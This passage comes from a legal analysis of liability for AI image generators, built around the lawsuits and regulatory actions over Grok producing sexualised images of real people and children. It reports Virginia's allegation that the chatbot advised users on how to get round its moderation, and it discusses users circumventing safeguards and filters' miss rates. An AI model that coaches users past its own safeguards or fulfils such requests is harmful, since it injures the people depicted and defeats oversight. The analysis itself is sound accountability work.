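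xAI moved the case to federal court. The judge refused St. Clair's request for an immediate order against the company but told xAI to explain why the court should not grant one later, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). By July the judge had ordered the case moved to Texas and refused to delay the move while St. Clair asked an appeals court to prevent it, as Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports.

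Al-Khatahtbeh's suit is the newest of these private cases. She asks the court to require prompt filters, output classifiers, and the removal of reported pictures within 72 hours. She also says she never had a Grok account or agreed to xAI's terms. State attorneys general have brought separate suits (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

### xAI's suits against users

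xAI has set out part of its own position in suits against users. In July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that Harwood used Grok to make CSAM and wrote prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, this is believed to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced. Stanciuc notes that xAI is also defending a claim in London's High Court over whether a developer is responsible for what its users make.

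xAI's argument is that it forbids this conduct and that the user is to blame. In a passage quoted by Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), xAI points out that its rules ban "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualising children. It says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. It also wants Harwood to pay its costs if his victims sue xAI, because its terms of service require users to cover such costs.

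The figures are evidence that xAI enforces its rules. But if many of the reports concerned pictures made with Grok, the figures are also evidence that xAI knew how often people misused Grok. The claim that Harwood defeated the safeguards may help xAI show that it took precautions, but it doesn't explain the plain requests that Grok fulfilled in January. A contract between xAI and Harwood doesn't reduce what xAI owes his victims, who did not sign it. At most, it lets xAI try to recover the money from Harwood afterwards, if he can pay.

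xAI's suit against St. Clair is about where she could sue. Fortune reports that xAI sued her almost immediately, claiming that she had broken its terms by not bringing her case in Texas. St. Clair called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. In August xAI asked the Texas court to keep its suit alive, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports.

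Both suits depend on terms of service, which don't always bind users. In August a federal judge in California refused to move a separate privacy case against xAI to Texas, according to PPC Land. The judge held that neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen displayed the terms conspicuously enough to form a contract. Goldman notes in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed* that both sides agreed the case would have moved if the terms had been binding. Harwood and St. Clair may have seen different screens, so the ruling doesn't decide their cases. Terms of service are even less help against people who never used Grok and appear only in somebody else's pictures.

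### The EU's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, settles some questions that American courts are still debating. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product however the developer supplies it. Anyone who suffers a covered injury can claim without proving fault, whether or not they used the product. If a defect and another person's act, such as the user's, together cause the damage, the developer still owes the victim full compensation.

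The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a model may qualify, but a company that releases open weights to attract paying customers probably does not.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses.

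The Directive's limits on what counts as damage may matter more. It covers psychological harm only if the harm is medically recognised, and an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. A woman who develops depression after a colleague circulates a fake nude picture of her could claim, but if she were humiliated without becoming ill, she would have to rely on other laws.

A developer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the developer knew is irrelevant. In a 1997 case about the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the industry usually knows. Researchers have published so much about how filters and concept erasure fail that a developer could hardly call those weaknesses undiscoverable. The defence also does not cover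 a well-known defect that nobody can fully repair.

Countries may decide not to allow this defence. Where they allow it, it depends on the state of scientific knowledge throughout the period in which the developer controls the product. If researchers publish a new weakness in June and a hosted generator still has it in July, the developer can't rely on the state of knowledge at launch.

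## Misleading safety claims and duties to assess risk before release

Public authorities can act before an injured person has proved negligence. They can sue a company under consumer-protection law if it promised safeguards that its image generator didn't have. In some countries they can also penalise a company for releasing a risky feature without assessing it first, even if nobody at the company knew of the danger.

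### When a safety promise is deceptive

Suppose Fernhill promises on its website that its editor "cannot make sexual pictures of real people", but the editor does so in about 1% of attempts. The promise is false whether or not Fernhill knows the miss rate, and under many American consumer laws a false promise is enough for liability.

It is harder to judge whether a rule is misleading than whether a promise is. "We prohibit sexual pictures of real people" may only tell users what they must not do, without promising that nobody will do it. But users may also take it to mean that Fernhill enforces the rule, which would be misleading if it had no filter. A precise claim, such as "our filter blocked 99% of prohibited requests in our June test", can be true even though the filter sometimes fails. Publishing a miss rate may therefore protect a developer from a suit over misleading claims, although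 it also proves that the developer knew about the failures.

Baltimore sued xAI, X and SpaceX in March 2026 under a city ordinance that follows Maryland's Consumer Protection Act. The complaint (Mayor and City Council of Baltimore, 2026) relies on three parts of the Act. The first forbids misleading statements that could deceive consumers, and the second forbids omitting a material fact if the omission tends to deceive. Neither mentions knowledge, and a company can violate both even if nobody is misled. The third covers, among other things, "knowing concealment" of a material fact with the intent that consumers rely on it. If Fernhill had never tested its editor, its promise could violate the first part, but it could not have knowingly concealed a miss rate it had never measured.

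In Virginia, knowledge matters mainly for the penalty. The state's Supreme Court held in *Owens v. DRS Automotive Fantomworks* (2014) that a seller can be liable for a misrepresentation it did not make knowingly, but a civil penalty requires a wilful violation. If the attorney general notifies a company by certified mail that a practice is illegal and the company continues, that is initial evidence of wilfulness. A company can escape liability by proving that it made an honest mistake despite having reasonable procedures to prevent one.

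Oregon has a lower standard for wilfulness. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct broke the law, so constructive knowledge is enough for the higher penalty.

| Claim | Does liability require knowledge? | Maximum penalty per wilful violation |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland: misleading statement or omission | No | Not limited to wilful violations |
| Maryland: knowing concealment | Yes | Not limited to wilful violations |
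| Virginia: misrepresentation | No | $2,500 |
| Oregon: misleading statement | No | $25,000 |
| Oregon: undisclosed known defect | Yes | $25,000 |

### The Virginia and Oregon suits

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over images generated by Grok, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk’s SpaceX* (2026). The defendants are SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that used the name xAI until October, when SpaceX renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence. No court has ruled on the allegations.

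Both states challenge the companies' claims that they had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and had deployed tools to stop prohibited pictures. Oregon disputes the first claim partly with evidence from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Nearly 30% of the sexualised pictures of children that the centre identified were still public on X at least a week later, as Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. The centre's sample contained 101 such pictures, which is too few for a precise estimate of X's removal rate, but leaving about 30 of them public is hard to reconcile with zero tolerance if X knew about the posts.

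On 14 January, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing. This claim is more specific, and a court can test it because it describes how a system works. However, it covered only the Grok account on X, so failures in Grok's app don't prove it false. Oregon would have to show that the account still made such edits, or that consumers reasonably took the announcement to mean that Grok as a whole was safe.

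Virginia's investigators also tested Grok. According to the state's complaint, moderation was inconsistent and the chatbot advised users on how to get round it. If the investigators kept records, their tests could be some of the strongest evidence in either case, because the investigators can testify about which requests they sent and when. But the tests alone would not prove that the company had no safeguards, because inconsistent moderation implies that some existed.

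Virginia alleges that Elon Musk led a decision to make Grok stand out from its competitors through sexual content. It quotes the companies' promotion of Grok's "rebellious streak", which The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) describes as a sign that executives knew about the potential for abuse. The slogan by itself is weak evidence of that knowledge, because "rebellious" might only mean rude. Internal messages about the alleged decision would be much better evidence.

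Oregon alleges that xAI has submitted more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children since the start of 2025, and that fewer than a tenth initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. Reports from xAI and X together rose 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026.

These numbers make it hard for the companies to deny general knowledge of child exploitation on their services. They are weaker evidence about Grok's safeguards, because X also reports material unrelated to Grok. The companies say they began searching for prohibited pictures in late December, so part of the January increase may be due to better detection.

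Oregon alleges that the companies failed to disclose known, significant defects when people received the product (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). The state must prove actual knowledge, but it should be enough that the companies knew their safeguards were weak, because that weakness is the alleged defect. Nobody at the companies need have known about a particular picture. When they learned of the weakness also matters, because a company can't disclose a defect it hasn't yet discovered.

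Oregon also argues that releasing Grok without adequate safeguards was an unconscionable trade practice, regardless of what the companies promised. It alleges that they lacked adequate testing before release, filtering of prompts and outputs, independent evaluation, and monitoring of how people defeated the safeguards. This resembles a negligence claim, but the state can bring it without a victim having to sue.

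The unconscionability claim may be Oregon's most difficult. The examples of unconscionable tactics in the state's law mostly concern sellers who knowingly exploit their customers, and the people who suffered most from Grok's pictures were often not customers. However, the list is not exhaustive. Oregon could also argue that X users were both customers and victims, because other people could edit the photos they posted.

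Oregon should find it easier to prove that the safety claims were misleading. According to Justia's summary of *State ex rel Rosenblum v. Living Essentials, LLC*, a case about an energy drink, the lower courts had required the state to prove that false statements were "material to consumer purchasing decisions". In 2023 Oregon's Supreme Court held that the two provisions in that case did not require this. If the same provisions apply to Grok, Oregon does not have to show that anyone joined X because of its rules on abuse.

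The total penalties depend on what the courts count as one violation. Oregon wants each misleading statement, omission and unconscionable tactic counted separately. Forty wilful violations would then cost the companies up to $1 million in Oregon, or $100,000 at Virginia's rate. If a Virginia court instead counted each misled account holder as a violation, a million account holders would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion. Both states also want court orders that prohibit the alleged practices and make the companies give up profits from any violations. An order requiring effective safeguards could matter more than the penalties.

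In a statement to Newsweek, a company spokesperson blamed users for "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company said it had acted promptly and that its classifiers now check every prompt and every finished picture. It described its protections as "designed to refuse" requests for explicit images of minors or real people.

Like xAI's defence in the Dutch case, the answer doesn't explain why Grok fulfilled plain requests during the surge. It also doesn't cover much of what people complained about, since a picture of someone in a bikini may not count as explicit. The reference to classifiers is a new factual claim about safeguards, so if it is false, the states could add it to their suits.

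The companies may also argue that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects them. Virginia has already overcome both defences at an early stage of a consumer-protection suit against TikTok. A judge in Richmond, where Virginia has now sued SpaceX, let that case proceed in October 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia’s Lawsuit Against TikTok Gets Green Light to Proceed in State Court* (2025). The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but Section 230 is a weak defence against a claim about a company's own promises, because no user wrote them.

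### Baltimore and California

Baltimore's suit makes similar claims, but some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. The city cites testimony that X's chief executive gave to the U.S. Senate in January 2024, including a promise of zero tolerance for computer-generated abuse images. Grok could not make images until August 2024, so the testimony could not have been false about Grok when it was given. The city also quotes assurances that "Spicy" mode did not accept photos of real people, but these come from a website whose address isn't xAI's, and Baltimore would have to prove that the defendants were responsible for it.

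The city also argues that the defendants admitted to "lapses in safeguards" through posts by the Grok account in early January. One of the posts ends with its own character count, which suggests that the chatbot wrote it. A chatbot's apology is poor evidence of what any employee knew. Musk's own denial covered only nude images: he said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" (Stempel, 2026). That could be true even if Grok had made thousands of pictures of children in underwear or swimwear.

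Baltimore also argues that, regardless of what the companies promised, they acted unfairly by causing serious harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid. A person who chooses not to use Grok still can't stop a stranger from uploading their photo. Maryland courts give weight to how federal authorities interpret unfairness, and federal law also requires weighing the harm against benefits to consumers or competition. The defendants could therefore point to the value of harmless edits, much as they could in a negligence case.

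California acted more quickly and less formally. On 16 January its attorney general, Rob Bonta, told xAI to stop creating or facilitating sexual pictures of people who had not consented, and pictures of minors in sexual conduct. The letter gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Bonta argued that the pictures themselves broke California law, so the state did not need to identify a false promise. The letter is a demand, not a court order, but it gave xAI formal notice that the state considered the conduct illegal, and xAI could hardly claim not to know this if it continued.

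### Duties to assess risk first

Under all these laws, an authority has to find either a false statement or a harmful practice. A duty to assess risk applies before release. Suppose Fernhill adds a button that lets users edit anyone's photo. If the law requires an assessment first and Fernhill skips it, Fernhill breaks the law on the day it releases the button, even if nobody ever misuses it.

A developer with no duty to assess risk before release might avoid testing because the results could prove that it knew of a danger. The duty counters that incentive by making the lack of results evidence against the developer.

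Britain's Online Safety Act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to their design or operation. The assessment must be "suitable and sufficient", so a company cannot simply mark every risk as low. On 12 January 2026, the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X that covers whether X met this duty. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

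The European Union's Digital Services Act similarly requires very large platforms, including X, to assess a new feature before release if it is likely to have a critical effect on certain risks, such as the spread of illegal content. On 26 January, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Both laws focus on services that spread content between users, so they apply more clearly to Grok's account on X than to its standalone app.

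Data-protection law can also cover the app, because a photo of an identifiable person is personal data. British and EU law both require a risk assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation on 3 February into how X and xAI had used personal data in Grok and whether they had built in safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for most EU purposes because the company's European base is in Dublin, opened an inquiry on 17 February. It covers both the duty to assess risk and the lawfulness of the processing. French prosecutors are conducting a separate criminal investigation.

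### Canada's findings

Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, reported in June on how X and xAI had assessed the risks. Canada's private-sector privacy law doesn't expressly require a written assessment, but it requires consent for most uses of personal information and allows only uses that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Dufresne found that the companies had failed the appropriateness requirement, partly because their assessments were poor.

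X had assessed an earlier image model, Aurora, but did not update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). By then Grok Imagine had been available for about eight months. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not Grok's account on X, arguing that the account only gave people another way to use existing features. The Commissioner disagreed because the account posts its pictures where anyone in the thread can see them, so the same edit can do much more harm there than in a private chat.

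xAI's assessment did mention that people might use realistic pictures for sexual exploitation and blackmail. It relied partly on limiting how much people could do without logging in, and rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. It did not consider that large numbers of users might make them. If xAI wrote this before the surge, as it appears to have done, the document is better evidence of foresight than any outsider's letter, because it shows that somebody at the company had thought of this kind of abuse. It also supports xAI's claim that it did not expect abuse on such a scale.

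According to the report, the companies told Dufresne that they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual pictures, and that they began investigating that day. This was one day before the start of the period in which, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, Grok posted 3 million sexualised pictures, and more than two weeks before X announced its restriction on the Grok account. The companies introduced their main technical measures on 8 January, a delay that Dufresne considered too long.

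X and xAI argued that users were responsible for the pictures and for obtaining consent. Dufresne replied that the companies had collected the photos and processed them with a tool they had built, hosted and offered commercially. He also held that a deepfake was personal information even though what it showed was false. In the London suit, the company argues that obviously fictitious pictures can't breach anyone's privacy. Dufresne accepted that checking consent might be impractical, but held that this made effective safeguards more important.

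The companies' evidence about their fixes did not satisfy Dufresne. X said that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half but did not give the starting number, so it is unclear how many remained. X also reported removing 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada, which shows how it handled some complaints but not how many pictures Grok had made. xAI gave no figures for its app and website, and said it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes there.

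xAI told Dufresne that from 14 January it applied the same preventive measures to its app and website as to the Grok account. Reuters began its tests of the chatbot that day and obtained sexualised pictures from most of its requests, both then and two weeks later. Unless Reuters' requests fell outside what xAI meant by sexualised deepfakes, the measures either did not reach the route that Reuters used or worked badly there.

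Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could demonstrate that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused, and the Commissioner can't order a company to follow such recommendations. They did agree to annual independent audits with statistics, regular monitoring and quarterly reports. They also agreed to provide evidence of their monitoring within six months, so it is due in December 2026.

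### The Amsterdam injunction

A Dutch court had already gone further. Offlimits, a nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, sent xAI and X a formal demand on 4 February because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026). It then sued, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled on 26 March under an urgent procedure that lets a judge make a preliminary order without a full trial.

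The order forbids the companies to generate or distribute sexual pictures that partly or fully undress people without their explicit permission, and also covers CSAM. The court's summary (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026) limits the ban to pictures of people who live in the Netherlands and to making or distributing pictures there. Offlimits (2026), the claimant, argues that the ban is worldwide in practice because Grok doesn't check where the people in photos live. The companies would indeed find it difficult to protect only Dutch residents without knowing who they are.

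Three companies each face a penalty of €100,000 for every day they disobey the court's order, up to €10 million, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026). If all three disobeyed for 100 days, the fines would total €30 million, a small sum for SpaceX, which was worth about $1.25 trillion when it bought xAI. Shepparton News reports that the court also ordered xAI not to offer Grok on X while in breach. Losing access to X's users could cost far more than the fines.

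The companies argued that they had introduced effective measures. But Offlimits had still made a video of a nude person with Grok, which the court held raised reasonable doubt about those measures, according to Briefly's *Dutch court bans xAI's Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*. One video can't show how often the measures fail, but it was enough for a preliminary ban on pictures the companies said they already prohibited.

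### What counts as proof that a safeguard works

The authorities relied on different kinds of evidence, and only some of them had to decide whether the safeguards worked.

| Authority | Evidence about the safeguards | Response to the companies' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam court | A nude video made despite the fixes | Doubted that they were effective and imposed a ban |
| Canadian Commissioner | The companies' documents and public research | Required figures and independent audits before accepting that they worked |
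| Virginia | Tests by the state's investigators | Alleges that moderation remains inconsistent |
| Oregon | Tests and investigations by others | Alleges that they did not fully solve the problem |
| Baltimore | Press reports and outside research | Alleges that users can easily get round them |
| California | News reports | Asked xAI to confirm what steps it was taking |

California's request was the easiest to satisfy because a company can list its steps without showing that any of them worked. Such a list was reasonable in the first week of an emergency. By June, Dufresne wanted results, which a long description of filters, monitoring and staff training did not show.

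The Amsterdam court's approach is the hardest for a developer to satisfy if other courts apply it strictly. Even a safeguard with a very low miss rate will let a prohibited image through after enough attempts, so a determined claimant could find a failure in almost any image generator. A strict standard is reasonable if the aim is to stop every such image, but it doesn't distinguish a company with excellent safeguards from one with hardly any.

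Audited statistics could make that distinction if the auditor reports the number and type of requests and tests every route to the generator. The auditor should also measure false alarms. Dufresne did not specify an acceptable miss rate, so a developer would not know in advance whether even good audited figures would be enough.

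## Criminal offences that require knowledge

A developer can lose a negligence or consumer-protection case even if nobody at the company knew about the picture. But the federal crimes that best fit illegal pictures require knowledge, and a prosecutor must prove that knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt. The prosecutor can charge the developer with making or distributing the picture, or with helping the user commit a crime.

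### What "knowingly" covers

Two American statutes cover most of the child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that an image generator might make. Section 2252A of the U.S. Code, *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography*, punishes anyone who knowingly transports, receives or distributes CSAM. It also punishes anyone who knowingly turns a picture of an identifiable child into CSAM and intends to distribute the result, an offence that closely fits image editing. *18 USC 1466A* applies to anyone who "knowingly produces, distributes, receives" an obscene picture of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The picture can be a drawing, and the minor need not exist. Prosecutors are using this statute against Steven Anderegg, the Wisconsin software engineer.

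Distributing such pictures carries 5 to 20 years in prison under either statute. A court can fine a company up to $500,000 for each felony, or twice what it gained from the crime if that is more.

The word "knowingly" doesn't by itself settle which facts a defendant has to know. The Supreme Court addressed this in *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994). Rubin Gottesman ran a video company and sold an undercover police officer tapes of a performer made before she turned 18. The statute, which is closely related to section 2252A, punished anyone who "knowingly transports or ships" a picture, if making it had involved a minor in sexually explicit conduct. Grammatically, Gottesman only had to know that he was shipping a tape.

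The Court rejected that reading because it would make criminals of innocent people. A shop that developed a customer's film and returned it without looking would be guilty if the photos turned out to show abuse. So would a courier who delivered a box labelled "film". By seven votes to two, the Court held that defendants must know both that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. Selling pornography made with adults is generally lawful, so the sale is a crime only because of the performer's age. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that the Court had rewritten the statute to save it. He would have struck it down.

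Lower courts have read section 2252A the same way. The defendant must know what the picture shows, but need not know that it is illegal.

### A picture that no employee has seen

Suppose a user uses Fernhill's editor to turn a photo of a real child into CSAM. The software generates the picture and sends it to the user, and nobody at Fernhill sees it.

Fernhill would have trouble arguing that its computers did all the work and it did nothing itself. In *United States v. Shaffer* (2007), Shaffer had kept CSAM in a folder that other people could copy from over a file-sharing network. He argued that he had not distributed the files because other people had copied them. The appeals court compared him to the owner of a self-service petrol station, who distributes petrol even though the customers work the pumps. But Shaffer knew what was in his folder. Fernhill doesn't know about this picture, so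 in that respect it is more like the shop that returns the film without looking.

A prosecutor could reply that Fernhill knows from its own tests that the editor sometimes makes such pictures, and that with enough users one is practically certain to appear. *X-Citement Video* is not a full answer to this argument, because the shopkeeper in the Court's example had no idea that anything was wrong. Still, a large courier company can be sure that some of its parcels contain illegal goods, and it would be odd to conclude that it knowingly carries each of them. Fernhill plays a larger part in the act than a courier does, because its system draws the picture, but that doesn't mean anyone at the company knows what this particular picture shows.

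Even if a company were taken to know whatever its software recorded, the output classifier's score would usually not help to prove knowledge, because the classifier would have blocked the picture if it had not rated it harmless. Cases near the threshold are harder. If Fernhill blocks pictures that score above 0.9 and releases one that scored 0.85, a prosecutor could argue that the company released it despite a clear warning. Fernhill could answer that prohibited pictures are so rare that most pictures scoring 0.85 are false alarms. Its records of how often reviewers had confirmed such scores would show whether that was true.

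The Tennessee teenagers' suit against xAI may force a court to consider these arguments, since some of their claims require proof that xAI committed CSAM offences. But the standard of proof is lower in a civil suit, so a ruling in their favour would not mean that a criminal jury would convict.

### Publishing forgeries of adults

The main federal offence for pictures of adults is in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to use an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate digital forgery of a person without their consent, if the publisher intends harm or the publication causes it. The Act exempts matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years. The maximum is three years for a forgery of a minor, and the prosecutor must prove an intent to humiliate, harass or otherwise abuse the minor,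 or to gratify someone's sexual desire.

The Act doesn't define "publish". If Fernhill's editor shows a picture only to the user who requested it, a court might well decide that Fernhill has not published it. The offence is more likely to apply to Grok's account on X, which posts pictures where anyone can see them. But many of the pictures in the winter surge showed people in bikinis or underwear, and the Act mainly covers nudity and sexual conduct.

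The prosecutor would also have to show what the company knew. The wording resembles the statute in *X-Citement Video*, with "knowingly" before the verb and the lack of consent in a list of conditions after "if". If courts follow the same reasoning, a publisher must know that the person did not consent, because consent separates this crime from lawful publication. A developer may know that many of its users never ask permission, but that wouldn't prove what it knew about a particular picture.

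Developers can't rely on Section 230 here, because it doesn't limit federal criminal law. The Act has its own defence for companies that only provide access to a network they don't control, but it doesn't cover creating the content, so it suits an internet provider much better than an image generator. Platforms must also remove intimate pictures within 48 hours of a valid request, but the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty through civil law.

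### Suppliers who know what their customers are doing

If the developer did not knowingly make or publish the picture, a prosecutor can still argue that the developer helped the user commit the crime. Under federal law, a person who aids a crime is as guilty as the one who commits it. The prosecutor has to prove that somebody committed the crime, that the defendant did something to further it, and that the defendant intended to help it succeed.

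The first of these requirements limits what a developer can be guilty of. If a user makes a fake nude picture of an adult and keeps it private, the developer has not aided a violation of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Some newer laws apply to makers of tools that produce such pictures, whether or not a user commits a crime.

Proving intent is usually the hardest part, because a supplier may know what a customer is doing and still want only the sale. The Supreme Court drew the basic distinction in two criminal cases in the 1940s. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), prosecutors accused merchants in upstate New York, whose sugar, yeast and cans had ended up in illegal distilleries, of joining the distillers' conspiracy. In the appeals court, Judge Learned Hand wrote that selling goods while knowing what the buyers would do with them was not enough. The seller had to "promote their venture himself,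 make it his own". The Supreme Court agreed that the merchants were not guilty, but on the narrower ground that they had not known of any conspiracy.

In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), by contrast, the Court upheld the supplier's conviction. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company in Buffalo, supplied morphine to a doctor in a small South Carolina town who was selling it illegally. By late 1939 it was shipping him enough each month for about 400 doses a day. Federal officials had already warned the company that doctors were using it as a source of illegal drugs, and it attracted large orders with advertising and discounts. The Court found "informed and interested cooperation, stimulation, instigation". It also considered the product important, because a seller of restricted drugs has more reason to ask what a huge order is for than a seller of sugar, which has many ordinary uses.

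Both defendants faced charges of conspiracy, which requires an agreement, but the distinction between selling and promoting has carried over to cases about aiding.

In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Court considered what an accomplice must know, and when. Justus Rosemond had taken part in a marijuana sale during which somebody fired a gun. Prosecutors argued that even if Rosemond wasn't the shooter, he had aided the separate crime of using a gun in a drug deal. The Court held that he was guilty of aiding that crime only if he had known about the gun early enough to walk away. Someone who actively takes part with that knowledge intends to help the armed crime, even if he would have preferred that nobody bring a gun.

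The Court expressly did not decide whether someone less involved would be guilty, such as a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use the weapon. Developers are more like the shop owner than like Rosemond, so the decision does not settle the most important question about them.

Two later civil cases suggest an answer. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism law. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their services and had done too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It described the companies' relationship with the group as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", much like that with any other user. But it said a supplier might be liable for providing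 routine services in an unusual way, or for selling especially dangerous goods.

*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) was also a civil case, but it depended on the criminal law of aiding. Mexico sued American gun companies, alleging that they kept supplying dealers who they knew were selling to traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most such suits unless they knowingly broke certain laws or aided someone who did. The Court unanimously held that Mexico's allegations were not enough. Mexico had not linked the companies to particular illegal sales, and its complaint that they failed to supervise their dealers described mostly inaction. A company that knows some people will misuse its products does not aid their crimes just by continuing to sell them, even if it could do more to prevent the misuse.

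### An analogy from copyright

In March 2026 the Court went further in a copyright case, *Cox v. Sony*. Cox provides internet access to millions of customers. A monitoring company had sent it more than 160,000 notices linking customers' connections to suspected piracy, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox issued warnings and suspended some accounts, but the music companies argued it should have done more.

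Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn’t Enough*, reports that the Supreme Court reversed a billion-dollar verdict against Cox because a company is not liable merely for continuing to provide service while knowing about infringement. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices, and the other two agreed with the result but did not join the opinion. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the opinion as saying that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

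By this standard, an ordinary image editor isn't tailored to abuse, because it has many lawful uses, but an app that only undresses people in photos probably is.

*Cox* concerns civil liability under copyright law, so it doesn't control criminal cases. Copyright's rules on helping an infringer come mostly from judges, while aiding a crime has its own statute and case law. The companies' roles also differ, because Cox carried files that its customers had chosen and that it had no part in making, whereas a hosted image generator makes the illegal picture.

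| Case | Type | What the defendant knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Falcone* (1940) | Criminal | At most, that buyers were distilling illegally | Not guilty |
| *Direct Sales* (1943) | Criminal | That one doctor was buying far more morphine than patients could need | Guilty |
| *Rosemond* (2014) | Criminal | Disputed whether he knew of the gun in advance | Sent back to the lower court |
| *Taamneh* (2023) | Civil | That a terrorist group used its service | Not liable |
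| *Smith & Wesson* (2025) | Civil, applying criminal law | Allegedly, that some dealers sold to traffickers | Suit could not proceed |
| *Cox* (2026) | Civil (copyright) | That notices linked particular accounts to piracy | Not liable |

### Three developers

The examples below show how these decisions might apply to Fernhill and two other invented companies, Oxcombe and Tarnley. In each, a user edits a photo of a real child into CSAM and sends it to other people, which is a crime under section 2252A.

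Fernhill knows only that misuse happens. Its tests show a miss rate of 1%, and it has read about similar pictures in the news. It is probably not guilty, because it did not know about the picture and, as a possible accomplice, it is in a similar position to the gun companies, which knew that some buyers were criminals.

Wilful blindness would not change this unless Fernhill had avoided learning about something more specific. For example, if a manager strongly suspected that one account was making CSAM and deleted its logs so that nobody could check, a court could treat Fernhill as knowing about that account. The prosecutor would still have to prove that Fernhill intended to help, because wilful blindness replaces only knowledge.

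An employee's intent could count as Fernhill's. American law generally holds a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a salesperson turned off a filter so that a well-paying customer could keep making CSAM, Fernhill could be guilty along with the salesperson. A company policy against this wouldn't necessarily protect Fernhill. An appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' antitrust conviction in 1972 even though the purchasing agent responsible had acted against company policy. If an engineer did the same as a private favour to a friend, Fernhill would have a much better defence.

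**Oxcombe** has specific knowledge. A school sends it a user's account name and a link to one of the pictures. A moderator opens the link, sees that the report is right, and closes the ticket without doing anything. The user makes 50 more pictures over the next month.

Oxcombe did not aid the first crime, because it learned of that crime too late. It did know about the user before the later ones, and could have closed the account. If a court applied *Rosemond* strictly, Oxcombe would have had the advance knowledge that an accomplice needs. Its intent is much less certain. By analogy with *Cox*, Oxcombe merely continued to serve somebody it knew was misusing its service. A prosecutor would point out that Oxcombe's system made each picture to order, and might compare Oxcombe to Direct Sales, which kept filling one doctor's morphine orders long after it should have been obvious that he was distributing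 the drug illegally. However, Direct Sales had also encouraged large orders, while Oxcombe only neglected to stop the user's requests.

The prosecutor may therefore prefer to charge Oxcombe with knowingly possessing or distributing CSAM, which would not require proof that Oxcombe wanted to help the user. If the reported picture is still on Oxcombe's servers and anyone with the link can open it, Oxcombe could be guilty because its moderator found the picture.

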